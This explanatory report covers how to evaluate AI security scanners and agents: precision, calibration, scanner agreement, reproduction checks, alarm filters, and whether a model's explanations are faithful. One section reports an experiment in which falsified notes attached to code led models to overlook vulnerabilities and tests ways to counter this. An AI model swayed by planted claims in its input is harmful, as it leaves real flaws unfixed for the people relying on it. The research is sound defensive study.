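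Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 271 security bugs that Mythos found and Firefox's own developers fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. These are very good results, but Mozilla does not say how many of the system's candidates its engineers rejected, so readers cannot calculate its precision.

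Published advisories are an even poorer basis for comparing tools. A CVE record is an entry in a public catalogue of known flaws, and the rules for creating one vary. Mozilla put 316 internally found bugs for Firefox 150, including some that Mythos did not find, into three CVE records. On Anthropic's dashboard, one flaw may have both a CVE record and a GitHub advisory. A count of identifiers can therefore be about a hundredth of the true number of flaws for one project and up to double it for another.

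A confirmed flaw may also never harm anyone. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity when it causes certain kinds of memory error, without building an attack to test whether it can be exploited. Engineers who run such tests can wrongly conclude that a bug isn't exploitable, and Mozilla would rather they spend the time on fixes. In most cases an attacker would need to combine several such bugs to take over the browser. The Tech Trenches newsletter article *AI Finds the Holes* cites VulnCheck's finding that attackers used about 1% of the flaws that received CVE records in 2025. That figure covers all CVEs and counts only known exploitation.

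### Why isolated functions and whole projects give such different results

In early experiments, Mozilla asked models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read risky Firefox code and point out flaws, but the method produced too many false positives to use widely. In 2026, it gave newer models a system in which they could write test cases, run them in Firefox and drop any suspected flaw they could not reproduce. The findings were more reliable, which Mozilla credits to both the better models and the better system. Because it changed both at once, its results don't show how much each contributed.

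An agent can check code outside the function it is examining. Each benchmark example for DeepVulGuard fitted within one function, but half of the alerts that developers discussed were wrong because of something elsewhere in the program. Similarly, a model given only the shop's page-number query can't tell that another function guards it, but an agent can open that function. The agent can also run the query with a malicious value and see that nothing happens, which removes many false positives before a person sees them.

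The kinds of flaw also differ. Most of the published findings on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for data. With the right test tools, these errors cause a crash that a program can detect, which gives the agent a clear answer. Whether a redirect is dangerous depends on who can change an address in a database, and no crash will reveal that. The dashboard does list flaws like the shop's, such as an SQL injection in the publishing platform Ghost that let visitors read the database without logging in. But a 94% confirmation rate for mostly memory errors may not hold for flaws in business rules.

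Finally, the judges applied different standards. One Microsoft developer agreed that an alert about an SSH key file, which holds login credentials, was a vulnerability, but dismissed it because anyone who could read the file would also have access to all the other password files. Anthropic would count such a finding as correct, because its confirmed total includes real bugs that nobody intends to fix. Part of the gap between 18% and 94% therefore exists because one study measured whether findings were useful to developers and the other measured whether the bugs were real. To find out what agents add, researchers would have to run one model on the same projects with and without tools, and have the same people judge all the findings by one standard.

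### When scanners disagree

Some companies compare scanners with each other because they do not know which flaws the code contains. Contrast Security, which sells software that monitors applications as they run, tried three AI scanning approaches on the same code base and reports that they agreed on 5% of findings. One of them used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for basic security checks. When Contrast ran a single scanner three times on identical code, the scanner reproduced only 17% of its findings. Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, also gives the company's estimate that a code base of two million lines costs about $315 to scan and that the results cost about $128,000 to triage. Contrast benefits if customers doubt AI scanners, and its triage estimate depends on its assumptions about how long triage takes.

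Contrast's summary gives the percentages but omits the rule for matching findings, and the percentages depend heavily on that rule. For the shop's order page, one scanner might report the search box where the text enters the program, while another reports the database query a dozen lines below. If findings must name the same line to match, this counts as a complete disagreement even though both scanners found the flaw. A looser rule, such as requiring only the same type of flaw in the same file, could match two unrelated findings.

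Even if the matching was perfect and 5% is the share of all distinct findings that all three scanners reported, the findings could be mostly false or all correct. Suppose three scanners in the earlier example each have 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate, and make their mistakes independently. All three will report about 26 of the 50 real flaws, but together they will raise about 635 distinct findings, mostly false ones that only a single scanner reported. Agreement is then 4%. Agreement would be about the same, 5%, for three scanners that never raise a false positive but each find a random third of the flaws, because all three would find about one flaw in 27 and at least one would find 19 in 27.

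When one scanner reports a flaw and another finds none in the same code, at least one of them is wrong, and only a test or a careful reading will show which. Keeping only the findings that all three scanners shared would be a good decision in the first case, though it would lose nearly half of the real flaws. In the second case, it would discard almost everything of value. Agreement can also mislead, as when a static analyser wrongly reports that code is safe and a model repeats the error.

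The 17% figure is more directly useful. A scanner that gives different results on identical code is reporting either different false flaws each time or different real ones. Either way, a single run that reports nothing is weak evidence that the code is safe.

### The flaws nobody reported

All the field results so far concern findings that a tool raised. To calculate recall, an engineer would also need to know how many flaws the tool missed, and nobody has a full list of the flaws in real software. Researchers can calculate recall on benchmarks because they start with known flaws. But known flaws may be easier to find than undiscovered ones, and a model may have read about them in training.

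Later discoveries show only that earlier searches were incomplete. Mozilla's system found a 15-year-old bug and a 20-year-old bug that years of testing with random inputs had missed. In its update, Anthropic reports that Mythos found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 as Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148. The earlier search may have been smaller in scope, but most of the code was presumably the same, so that search must have missed many flaws. No comparable later search is available yet to show what Mythos missed. Mozilla says it has not found all of Firefox's hidden bugs.

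The total number of flaws in a program can be estimated from two separate searches, much as ecologists estimate an animal population from two catches. If each search confirms 40 flaws and 32 of them appear in both, the estimated total is 40 × 40 / 32, or 50. The method assumes that the searches are independent. Two language models trained on similar material may both miss the same ten difficult flaws, and the estimate will then leave those ten out, so it is better treated as a lower limit.

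A search that finds nothing is more informative when there is a record of what it tried. In earlier years, researchers escaped Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer, by altering objects that more privileged code relied on. Mozilla then locked those objects. Its logs show that the models tried this route many times in 2026 and failed. This is fairly good evidence that the defence works, and much better evidence than an empty report from a tool that may not have tested it.

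### What a stated confidence of 90% means

Many tools attach a confidence score to each finding. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the tool is right, so that about 90 of every 100 findings with a score of 90% are real. The usual measure of how far scores miss this is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into groups with similar scores, take the difference between the average score and the share of correct answers in each group, and average these differences, giving larger groups more weight:

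ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share correct − average score|

Suppose a tool gives 60 findings a score of 90%, and 45 of them (75%) are real. It gives another 40 findings a score of 60%, and 20 of them (50%) are real. The scores are 15 points too high for the first group and 10 points too high for the second. Weighting each gap by the group's share of the findings gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13, where zero would be perfect.

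*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested how well models judge the security of code they wrote themselves. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next each wrote Python programs for 100 tasks prone to security mistakes, then stated how likely each program was to be secure. The researchers ran every program and counted it as secure only if it passed its ordinary tests and resisted an attack. Judging one's own code is a different task from judging a security finding, so the results do not carry over directly. Two of the three models were also already old when the study appeared in June.

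Only about 6% of Qwen's programs, 14% of GPT-4o-mini's and 17% of Gemini's were secure, and all three models were overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.41 for Qwen and 0.25 for Gemini. Of all GPT-4o-mini's programs, 34% had a confidence of at least 80% and still failed. Siddiq and colleagues at one point treat that 34% as the failure rate among the confident answers, but that rate is at least 71%, because at most 14% of all the programs could have been both confident and secure. The same calculation gives at least 51% for Gemini and at least 86% for Qwen.

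The study is somewhat unfair to the models, however, because the researchers told each model to assume that its program passed the ordinary tests, then counted programs that failed those tests as insecure. When they looked only at working programs, the ECE fell to 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen and to 0.15 for Gemini. The models were still overconfident, but a good part of the original error came from broken code.

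Calibration was worse on real projects, where the models had to repair known flaws in existing code. The study's tables give inconsistent values, but the error rose for every model. Many of the repairs did not build, and even among those that did, the ECE was about 0.5 for all three models. A score that looks reasonable on small, complete programs is therefore a poor guide to work inside a large code base, for much the same reason that DeepVulGuard's precision fell.

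Changing the prompt also changed the scores. When the researchers told the models to list possible weaknesses before giving a score, GPT-4o-mini's error fell to about 0.07 at the most random settings. With randomness turned off, the same instruction raised Gemini's error from about 0.25 to 0.70. A vendor that rewrites its prompt may therefore change what a score of 90% means without telling anyone.

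If a tool has a good record on similar code, a reviewer can expect about one in ten findings scored at 90% to be false, but she can't tell from the score which ones. The correct score also depends on how common flaws are. If a tool was calibrated on a test set in which half the examples are flawed, a score of 90% means that the evidence is nine times as likely for a flawed example as for a harmless one. In the program with 50 flaws in 10,000 places, the odds before any evidence are 50 to 9,950. Multiplying them by nine gives 450 to 9,950, or a probability of about 4%. If the tool still displays 90%, the reviewer should expect about 22 false findings for every real one.

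A confidence score does not measure how much damage a flaw could do, though people use it that way. In the DeepVulGuard study, 44% of the comments about confidence scores described using them to rank alerts by importance, and 39% showed confusion about what the scores meant. A tool can be almost certain of a trivial flaw and unsure about one that would expose every customer's address. A high score also does not show whether the tool missed other flaws, or whether the model reached a correct verdict for the right reason.

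A team can check the scores against its own records by noting, for each finding, the score and what the engineers eventually concluded. This takes a fair number of findings, because chance has a large effect on small samples. With 50 findings in the 90% group, a perfectly calibrated tool could easily be right on 41 to 49 of them, so a small shortfall means little. If only 30 of the 50 are real, the team has good reason to stop reading the score as a probability, although it may still be useful for deciding which findings to look at first.

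## Machine checks before a person looks

A confidence score can put findings in a better order, but it doesn't reduce how many an engineer has to read. To do that, many teams run machine checks, which test findings automatically before a person judges them. A check may try to reproduce the flaw, use a language model to filter a static analyser's alarms, or use a second model to review what another tool reported. Each of these can also discard real flaws, and a team won't notice if it knows only how many findings a check removed.

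### Reproducing the flaw

Reproduction automates what the shop's engineer did when she typed her malicious reference. Given the code and a suspected flaw, the check builds the software, creates an input meant to trigger the flaw, runs the program on it and watches for something that should not happen. If that happens, the engineer receives the input as a proof of concept, with a record of what the program did.

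An automated check usually detects a memory error by the crash it causes. Many of these errors do no visible damage at first, so engineers build the program with a sanitizer, extra code that stops the program as soon as the error occurs. A flaw in access rules causes no crash, so the check also needs a description of who is allowed to do what. To test whether a forum moderator can edit a board she doesn't manage, the check has to log in as her, attempt the edit and compare the result with that description, under which the edit should fail.

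The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, was the largest public test of automated reproduction. It ended in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the final using the organisers' database and the code of all seven finalist systems. The systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on open-source C and Java programs. The organisers had planted flaws in these programs, most of them modelled on old flaws. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

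The scoring reflected how much work each result would save a developer. A patch earned 3 to 6 points. An input that triggered a flaw earned only 1 or 2, since it "only proves the bug exists", and a correct verdict on a static analyser's alert earned at most 1. Teams could gain up to 7 points by correctly linking the evidence about a flaw, or lose up to 7 by linking it wrongly. A team lost only 6% of its points on a project if half its submissions there were wrong, although developers would probably have stopped reading its reports.

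Together, the seven systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. In the semifinal a year earlier, competitors had found 37%, as The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) reports. DARPA put the cost of each successful task at about $152. It also counted 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. Zhang and colleagues later counted 63 planted flaws in the scored projects and 25 previously unknown ones, 12 of which the systems patched. A company running one of the systems would probably find fewer flaws than all seven found together.

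Language models account for only part of these results. Zhang and colleagues also tried ordinary fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs without using a language model. It triggered 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Six of the AI systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that this fuzzing had missed. Triggering some of those flaws required a complicated file, such as a spreadsheet, or text that met a condition random changes rarely satisfy. A model could read the code, work out the condition and write a short program to produce the input.

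### What a successful reproduction proves

Successful reproduction is strong evidence that a flaw exists, because the result comes from running the software rather than from the model's reasoning. But the reproduced flaw may not be the one the finding describes. The winning system in the AI Cyber Challenge matched inputs that caused real crashes to two static-analyser alerts that were invalid and unrelated to the crashes. A test of the shop could go wrong in a similar way if the check logged in as an administrator and reported a flaw because it could see every order, which administrators are allowed to do.

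Many reproductions can come from a single flaw. One finalist's system produced more than 1,200 inputs that all triggered the same planted flaw. Tools therefore try to remove duplicates, usually by comparing where and how the program crashed, but this can hide distinct flaws. Five planted overflows in one function differed only by line number, and some systems merged them.

Theori, the security company whose system came third in the challenge, used its commercial scanner, Xint, on 28 applications that AI models had written or rewritten. Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* reports that 8,827 detections yielded 434 verified flaws. Removing duplicates left 513 distinct findings and accounted for 99% of the drop. The proof-of-concept stage removed the other 79, or 15% of the distinct findings.

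It is unclear whether Theori reproduced the 434 findings. In describing its method, Theori mentions a proof of concept for 85% of the findings and claims to have proved that they were exploitable. But in its caveats, it describes the same findings as "not exploit-proven" and "not run as live exploits". It also says there that it removed about 4% of the findings in both groups of applications, whereas its own counts give 6% for the one rewritten application and 25% for the 27 new ones. If Theori only reread the code carefully, its check was weaker than reproducing the findings. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* reports the proof-of-concept exploits without the caveats.

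Even a live exploit is weak evidence that a flaw matters. The largest group in Theori's results, 93 of the 434, was ways to exhaust a server's resources. Most had a high severity score, but often the attacker would have to fill the application with data first, or the flaw would work only on a certain kind of server. For example, an exploit might stop a test copy of a shop with a million invented orders from responding, but hardly slow down the real shop, which has a few hundred. Xint advises treating the number of high-severity flaws in this group as an upper limit on their real impact.

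In the AI Cyber Challenge, the systems usually sent inputs through a harness, a small program that passes data directly to the code under test. In the finished product, other code may reject an attacker's data before it reaches that point. A crash report doesn't show whether an attacker can reach the flaw or what they would gain, so the engineer has to find out.

### When reproduction fails

Failed reproduction is harder to interpret. Several systems in the final missed flaws that ordinary fuzzing could trigger, for reasons unrelated to whether the flaws were real. One flaw in systemd, which manages services on Linux, caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems ran it only once and discarded a valid proof when no crash occurred. Another flaw was visible only with a particular sanitizer. Several teams had included that sanitizer,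 but only one handled the flaw correctly. The network analyser Wireshark took up about a terabyte of disk space when built with all its harnesses, which probably caused two systems to fail.

Some inputs are also hard to create. None of the systems triggered either of two flaws in curl that required several steps of encryption or similar transformations, because the models' errors accumulated from one step to the next. In one Java project, a shallow flaw kept making the program time out, so fuzzing never reached the deeper ones.

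Some practitioners nevertheless treat unreproduced findings as false, including one team in Kholoosi and colleagues' survey. Xint comes close to doing the same when it describes the 15% of findings it didn't prove as consistent with its usual false positive rate of under 25%.

Deleting every finding that a check fails to reproduce discards more real flaws when the tool is more accurate. Suppose a check reproduces 85% of real flaws and never reproduces a false one. If 20 of a tool's 100 findings are real, the check confirms 17 and leaves 83, of which 3 are real. A team that deletes the 83 loses few flaws and saves a lot of reading. If 80 of the 100 are real, the check confirms 68 and leaves 32, of which 12 are real. Deleting those 32 is a poor decision, since more than a third of them are real.

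It is safer to label such findings "not reproduced" and record what the check tried. Three of the finalist teams went further and let their systems submit patches for some flaws that they had not reproduced. They limited the number of these patches and submitted them late, in one case 30 minutes before the deadline. DARPA reported that three of the 11 patches for previously unknown flaws came without an input that reproduced the flaw.

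A team that relies only on reproduction cannot dismiss a false alarm. The organisers gave the finalists 13 static-analyser alerts, eight valid and five invalid. Systems that relied on matching alerts to working inputs could confirm a valid alert but could not show that an alert was invalid. Two systems that relied mainly on a language model's judgement classified 10 and 9 of the 13 alerts correctly. Those scores are only slightly better than the eight a system would get by answering "valid" every time, but 13 alerts are too few to judge the method.

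### Filtering a static analyser's alarms

A filter reads the analyser's warning and the code, and looks for reasons to dismiss the warning. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, tested three agent programs as filters with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek Chat, which are older than the best models now available. Their main test used 2,740 small Java programs from the OWASP Benchmark, slightly more than half of which contained a known flaw. Nearly all the harmless programs (98.3%) triggered a warning from at least one of four static analysers. One of these programs stores a visitor's text in a table under one label, then retrieves fixed text stored under a different label and uses it in a system command. The analysers could not tell the two entries apart, so they warned that the visitor controlled the command.

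The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 in a program called SWE-agent, reduced the share of harmless programs still flagged to 6.3%, compared with 23.0% when the same model answered from a single prompt. The agent did better because it looked things up. In about half of the 256 successful cases the researchers examined, it had read a file other than the one with the alarm, such as a settings file that replaced an unsafe default. In another case, it used a small calculation to show that the dangerous branch of the code would never run.

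Xiong and Zhang also tested the agent on 50 alarms from recent C and C++ projects that the model could not have seen in training. The agent recognised 21 of the 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one of the 28 real ones. With a single prompt, the model recognised only 8 of the false alarms, and it did no better when the prompt included the files the agent had read. The model seems to have needed to work through the evidence in steps, although the sample was small.

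The best combination performed much worse on the benchmark programs that contained flaws. It dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws (22%), and these errors were very unevenly distributed.

| Type of flaw | Real flaws that the filter dismissed |
|---|---|
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Injection into system commands | 2.4% |
| Cookie without the setting that restricts it to encrypted connections | 50.0% |
| Weak encryption | 77.2% |
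| Weak hashing, for example of passwords | 84.5% |

For injection, the model can follow the attacker's text through the code, but judging whether an encryption method is strong enough takes security knowledge and an understanding of what the data is for. The model sometimes dismissed encryption alarms as advice about good practice, or assumed a protection that didn't exist.

The share of false alarms removed can therefore be misleading on its own. In a test on 50 alarms from real Java projects, GPT-5 with the OpenHands agent recognised 93% of the false ones, the best result. But the study's figures imply that it also dismissed two thirds of the real flaws. DeepSeek Chat with the same agent dismissed no real flaws, but recognised only 39% of the false alarms. A team comparing filters needs to know both the share of false alarms removed and the share of real flaws dismissed, ideally for each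 type of flaw.

Agents also kept some false alarms about weak encryption because the same code showed error details to visitors. That might be a real problem, but an engineer who opens an alarm about encryption will probably look in the wrong place. DeepSeek Chat was especially prone to straying from the original alarm. In 145 cases it gave the right answer from a single prompt but the wrong one as an agent, usually after it started searching for other weaknesses.

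Filters also need a rule for technical failures. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes a filter that keeps every alarm in a batch if the call to the model fails, takes too long or returns an unreadable answer. The engineer then has more to read, but a technical failure cannot silently discard an alarm about a real flaw. The rule does not protect against a readable answer that is wrong.

### Looking for the flaws a filter removed

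Suppose a static analyser raises 1,000 alarms, of which 50 are real, so its precision is 5%. A fairly good filter removes 855 of the 950 false alarms and 2 of the 50 real ones. That leaves the engineer with 143 alarms, of which 48 are real, so precision rises to 34%. She reads about three alarms for every real flaw instead of 20, and misses only 4% of the real flaws the analyser found.

She would like to find those two flaws, but they are somewhere among 857 dismissed alarms. If she reads a random sample of 100, the probability that it contains neither is:

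757/857 × 756/856 = 0.78

Her sample has only a 22% chance of including a lost flaw. To raise the chance to 90%, she would have to read about 586 of the dismissed alarms, which would undo much of the benefit of filtering.

In *Sifting the Noise*, one researcher took about 20 hours to judge 48 alarms by hand, or 25 minutes each. At that speed, even the sample of 100 would take about 42 hours, and all 857 would take 357 hours. An engineer who knew the code would be faster, but is unlikely to read several hundred dismissed alarms just to check the filter. Running the filter on all 1,000 alarms would cost about $150 at the price Xiong and Zhang report for their best combination.

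A random sample is better at exposing a bad filter. If the filter had removed 11 of the 50 real flaws, close to the 22% loss on the benchmark, a sample of 100 of the 857 dismissed alarms would include at least one of those flaws about three times in four. But even a sample with no real flaws would be compatible with around 20 lost flaws at the usual 95% confidence level.

The engineer can catch more of the filter's mistakes by reading more of the alarms it is likely to get wrong. With losses like those in the table, she could read every dismissed alarm about encryption and only a few about SQL injection. She would first have to measure the losses for her own filter, for example by running it on old alarms her team has already confirmed. Xiong and Zhang advise against letting a filter suppress alarms automatically. That advice is sensible for encryption and cookies, but for injection the measured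 losses are low enough that a busy team might reasonably accept them.

### Asking a second model

Another check is to give a second model the code and the first tool's claims and ask for its own verdict. Liu and Gao's experiment with falsified notes showed that the second model may repeat the first tool's mistake. Their October 2026 preprint also examines how often models check such claims and tests ways to make them do so.

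The researchers used 916 pairs of vulnerable functions and their fixed versions. They attached the false assurances, which cited a line number for the missing check, to vulnerable functions, and the false alarms to fixed ones. They compared the results with those for true notes about the same operations, so any difference came from whether the notes were true. Each main comparison used fewer than 100 functions, and not all 11 model configurations were tested on every set.

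False assurances reduced detection most in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, by 19 percentage points each. Detection by DeepSeek's chat model fell from 75% to 64%. Some models hardly changed, partly because they called almost every function vulnerable whatever the notes claimed. But false alarms raised DeepSeek's accuracy on fixed functions from 67% to 79%.

DeepSeek disputed at least 80% of the false alarms in its answers but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked the same model to check each claim separately, it rejected 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually recognise a false assurance but often didn't check.

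One remedy is a separate call in which the model checks each of the analyser's claims against the code, quotes the line that settles it, and marks the claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear. The model that judges the function then receives the results, including a list of the claims that the code contradicts. On 300 new pairs, this raised DeepSeek's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen-Plus rose from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance.

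Telling the model to be careful was less reliable. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify improved detection by 18 points in an early trial but by only 8 on a new set of functions, a gain that could again be due to chance. Asking the model to judge the code before it saw the notes raised detection by about 5 points. Text around the code can sway a model's verdict, so a second opinion is worth more if it rests on lines of code than on another tool's conclusions.

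Separate verification also makes mistakes. When DeepSeek checked the true notes, it rejected 45% of the accurate warnings. This did not reduce its overall accuracy in the final test, where the judging model still received the whole function. But a team that automatically deleted every warning the verification call rejected could miss many real flaws.

In the shop example, the analyser's most dangerous claim is that text from the shop's own database is safe. A second model that is given this claim as fact may skip the nightly program that prepares the delivery list. To check the claim separately, a model would have to trace where the delivery notes came from, which means opening the code behind the customer's form. Liu and Gao's models had no such access, so whether separate verification works as well for agents that can search a whole project remains to be tested.

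## Kinds of explanation and whether they match the model's reasoning

A finding that passes the automated checks reaches the engineer with an explanation of why the tool raised it, which may be a path through the code, a few highlighted lines or several paragraphs of confidently worded text. The engineer will probably use the explanation to decide whether the finding is real, so it matters whether it is correct. With an AI tool, it can also matter whether the explanation describes how the model reached its verdict, because a model can write a good argument for a verdict it reached in some other way.

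### Plausible, true and faithful

An explanation is plausible if the reader finds it convincing, true of the code if its claims match what the program does, and faithful if it describes what actually determined the model's answer. An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two, as some invented cases from the shop show.

Suppose a filter closes the order-page finding and explains that the shop generates every order reference itself, so visitors can't type one. An engineer who doesn't know the page may well find this explanation plausible, but it is false. If the model relied instead on a mistaken note from the static analyser, the explanation is also unfaithful.

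Suppose a model reports the delivery-list flaw and correctly explains that a malicious note saved in the afternoon takes effect after midnight. The engineer finds this far-fetched because the text comes from the shop's own database. The model may have flagged the program only because it flags every query built by pasting text together. If so, the explanation is true, but it is neither plausible to the engineer nor faithful to the model's reasoning.

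Finally, a tool might highlight the variable name `user_input` as the reason for the page-number finding. If the finding disappears when someone renames the variable, the highlight is faithful. But it will not convince the engineer, and the name does not make the query dangerous.

The engineer needs only a true explanation to fix the order page, but its faithfulness to the model's reasoning matters when she decides how far to trust the model on code she has not checked. If the model's verdicts depend on variable names, it will make mistakes wherever developers choose different names, even if its explanations have been sensible so far.

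### A static analyser's rule and trace

For the order page, the analyser gives the rule that fired and a data-flow trace, which lists each step from the search box to the database query with its line number. This explanation is almost guaranteed to match the analyser's reasoning, because the analyser raised the finding when it found that route under that rule. Running it again on the same code will also give the same result. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to leave detection to the analyser and use a language model only to explain the result.

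A faithful trace can still lead to a wrong conclusion. The route in the page-number finding is real, but it passes through the whole-number check, which the analyser doesn't recognise. The engineer can find this mistake quickly because the trace shows her where that check is.

Many analysers' messages are too terse for developers to understand, and a language model can expand them. But an early prototype by Johnson and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the warning, the nearby code and some project context. It left out the rule's definition, so the model could paraphrase the warning but could not identify which conditions the analyser had checked. The prototype's fixed layout also sometimes led the model to explain false positives as if they were real flaws.

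In the later version, an agent must consult the rule and the project's code before it writes an explanation, and it is not allowed to change the analyser's verdict. The engineer can compare the explanation with the rule and the trace. The explanation is faithful if it matches what the analyser did, which is much easier to establish than what went on inside a language model. But it adds no independent evidence that the flaw is real, because the agent has to explain the verdict whether or not it is correct.

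### Scores for how much each line contributed

A model trained to label code as vulnerable or safe has no explicit rule to show. Researchers have mostly tried to explain such models by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for ML/DL-based Software Engineering* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 108 studies and found that in most work on vulnerability detection, researchers look for the important tokens, the words and symbols into which a model divides code. The review found no agreement on how to evaluate the explanations, and in many cases researchers relied partly on their own intuition about what a good one looks like.

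Three common explanation methods are LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. LIME makes many altered copies of the code, records the model's score for each, and fits a weighted sum that approximates the model's scores for code close to the original. The weights are the explanation. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It averages how much the model's score changes when a piece of code is added to different combinations of the other pieces. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) gives the formulas for all three methods.

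Integrated gradients starts from a neutral input, such as a row of blank tokens, and gradually changes it into the real one. The score for piece *i* of the input is:

IG<sub>i</sub> = (x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x<sub>i</sub>] dα

Here *x* is the real input, *x′* is the neutral one and *f* is the model's score for "vulnerable". As α goes from 0 to 1, x′ + α(x − x′) moves from the neutral input to the real one. The fraction after the integral sign is the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when piece *i* changes slightly. The integral averages the gradient along this path, and the first bracket multiplies that average by the total change in piece *i*.

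Suppose a simple model gives the score 0.9 × *p* × *q*, where *p* is 1 if the code pastes text together and 0 if it doesn't, and *q* is 1 if the code contains a database command and 0 if it doesn't. Both are 1 for the order page, so its score is 0.9, and both are 0 for the neutral input. On the way from the neutral input to the order page, *p* and *q* both equal α. The gradient for each is 0.9 × α, which averages 0.45, so each contributes 0.45. Together they add up to 0.9, the full difference between the two scores.

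SHAP also gives 0.45 to each, because the piece added second raises the output by 0.9 and each piece is added second in half of the orderings. LIME can give anything from 0.45 to 0.9, depending on how much more weight it gives copies close to the original. Even for a model this simple, the explanation depends partly on the method and its settings. The scores also don't show why either piece matters. An engineer can see that the model responded to pasting and to a database command, but she still has to work out whether an attacker controls the text.

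Integrated gradients needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial language model rarely have. LIME needs only the model's answers, but many of them for each finding.

### Do detectors respond to the vulnerable lines?

Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating line-level localization ability of learning-based code vulnerability detection models*, compared contribution scores with the lines that were actually vulnerable. They added up the token scores for each line and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. Each truly vulnerable line had a target value of 1 and every other line had 0. They called the result Detection Alignment (DA):

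DA = Σ min(line's score, line's target) / Σ max(line's score, line's target)

A perfect match gives 1. If a detector misses a vulnerable function altogether, its DA for that function is 0.

The researchers trained three small models, CodeBERT, LineVul and CodeT5-Small, on three collections of C and C++ functions and tested them all on one of the collections. The best detector had an F1 score of 0.93, so both its precision and its recall were high. But its average DA was 0.08 to 0.12, depending on how the researchers calculated the contributions, and no detector scored above 0.14 by any method.

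In one function, the real flaw was a call to `strcpy`, which copies text without checking whether it fits. CodeBERT correctly labelled the function as vulnerable, but several other lines had high scores, including a harmless call to `memcpy`, another copying command. Of the 10,018 vulnerable examples in the model's training data, 766 contained `memcpy` and only 36 contained `strcpy`. The model had probably learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerable code, so its correct answer here was partly luck.

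Pintore and colleagues conclude that non-vulnerable lines caused most of the correct verdicts, but the average DA is weak evidence for that. For example, if a 30-line function has one vulnerable line that scores 1 and 29 other lines that score 0.2 each, its DA is 1 / (1 + 5.8), or about 0.15, even though the detector scores the vulnerable line five times as high as any other. No average in the study is that high. Low values therefore show that the contributions are spread widely, but the vulnerable line may still score highest. Some spread is also reasonable, because whether copied data fits in a buffer depends on the earlier line that allocates the buffer.

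There are other reasons to treat these results with caution. Missed flaws lower the average for weak detectors, though they can't explain much of the low result for a model with an F1 score of 0.93. About 40% of the vulnerable functions were too long for the models, which received only the beginning, so some of the vulnerable lines may have been cut off. The models are also small classifiers, far less capable than current language models. Still, the `strcpy` example shows why a high accuracy score does not establish that a model recognises the flaw itself.

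### The smallest change that reverses the verdict

A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to the code that would have changed the model's answer. For the order page, an ideal counterfactual would replace the pasted text with a placeholder, which would lead the model to classify the query as safe. A counterfactual is often more useful than a highlighted line because it also suggests a fix.

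*Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Murali and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for explaining the predictions of models that reviewed code changes at Facebook. The method hides a few tokens, uses a second model to propose natural replacements, and tests whether the reviewing model's prediction changes. In one illustration, a model predicts that a code change will spread untrusted data through a program, and the counterfactual shows that the prediction depends on a variable being named `content`. A developer who sees this has good reason to doubt the prediction, because the name alone doesn't make the data untrusted.

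The replacements have to be natural because models' predictions are often unreliable on nonsensical code. In another example, the method could have reversed a prediction about slow code by making a function return 5, which would not have helped the developer find what was slow. Cito and colleagues therefore discard such changes. This makes sense for a developer fixing one problem, but someone deciding whether to buy the tool might want to know how easily nonsensical changes reverse its predictions.

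DisCERN builds counterfactuals from existing code (Wijekoon and Wiratunga, *A user-centred evaluation of DisCERN*, 2023). Given a vulnerable function, it finds the most similar function that the detector classifies as safe. It then ranks the vulnerable function's tokens with a method such as LIME and swaps in statements from the safe function, starting with the highest-ranked tokens, until the detector changes its classification.

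That stopping rule is a weakness if someone treats the result as a repair. The detector may be wrong about the new code, and a borrowed statement may not fit the program around it. If a detector accepted a fix that only removed script tags, like the one from DeepVulGuard, the change would be a faithful counterfactual and might look plausible, but the database would still be open to SQL injection.

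A similar test can check other kinds of explanation. *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) removes the part of the code that an explanation singles out and runs the detector again. If the result changes, that part was necessary for the original result. The study separately measures whether explanations identify the root cause of a flaw, because the lines that influenced the detector may not be the ones that made the code vulnerable.

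### A language model's own account

Most AI tools that practitioners now use give explanations in ordinary text. For the order page, a language model might write that the program pastes the reference into a query without cleaning it, so an attacker can change the query. Such explanations are easy to read and can include details that a score or a trace leaves out, such as what an attacker would gain.

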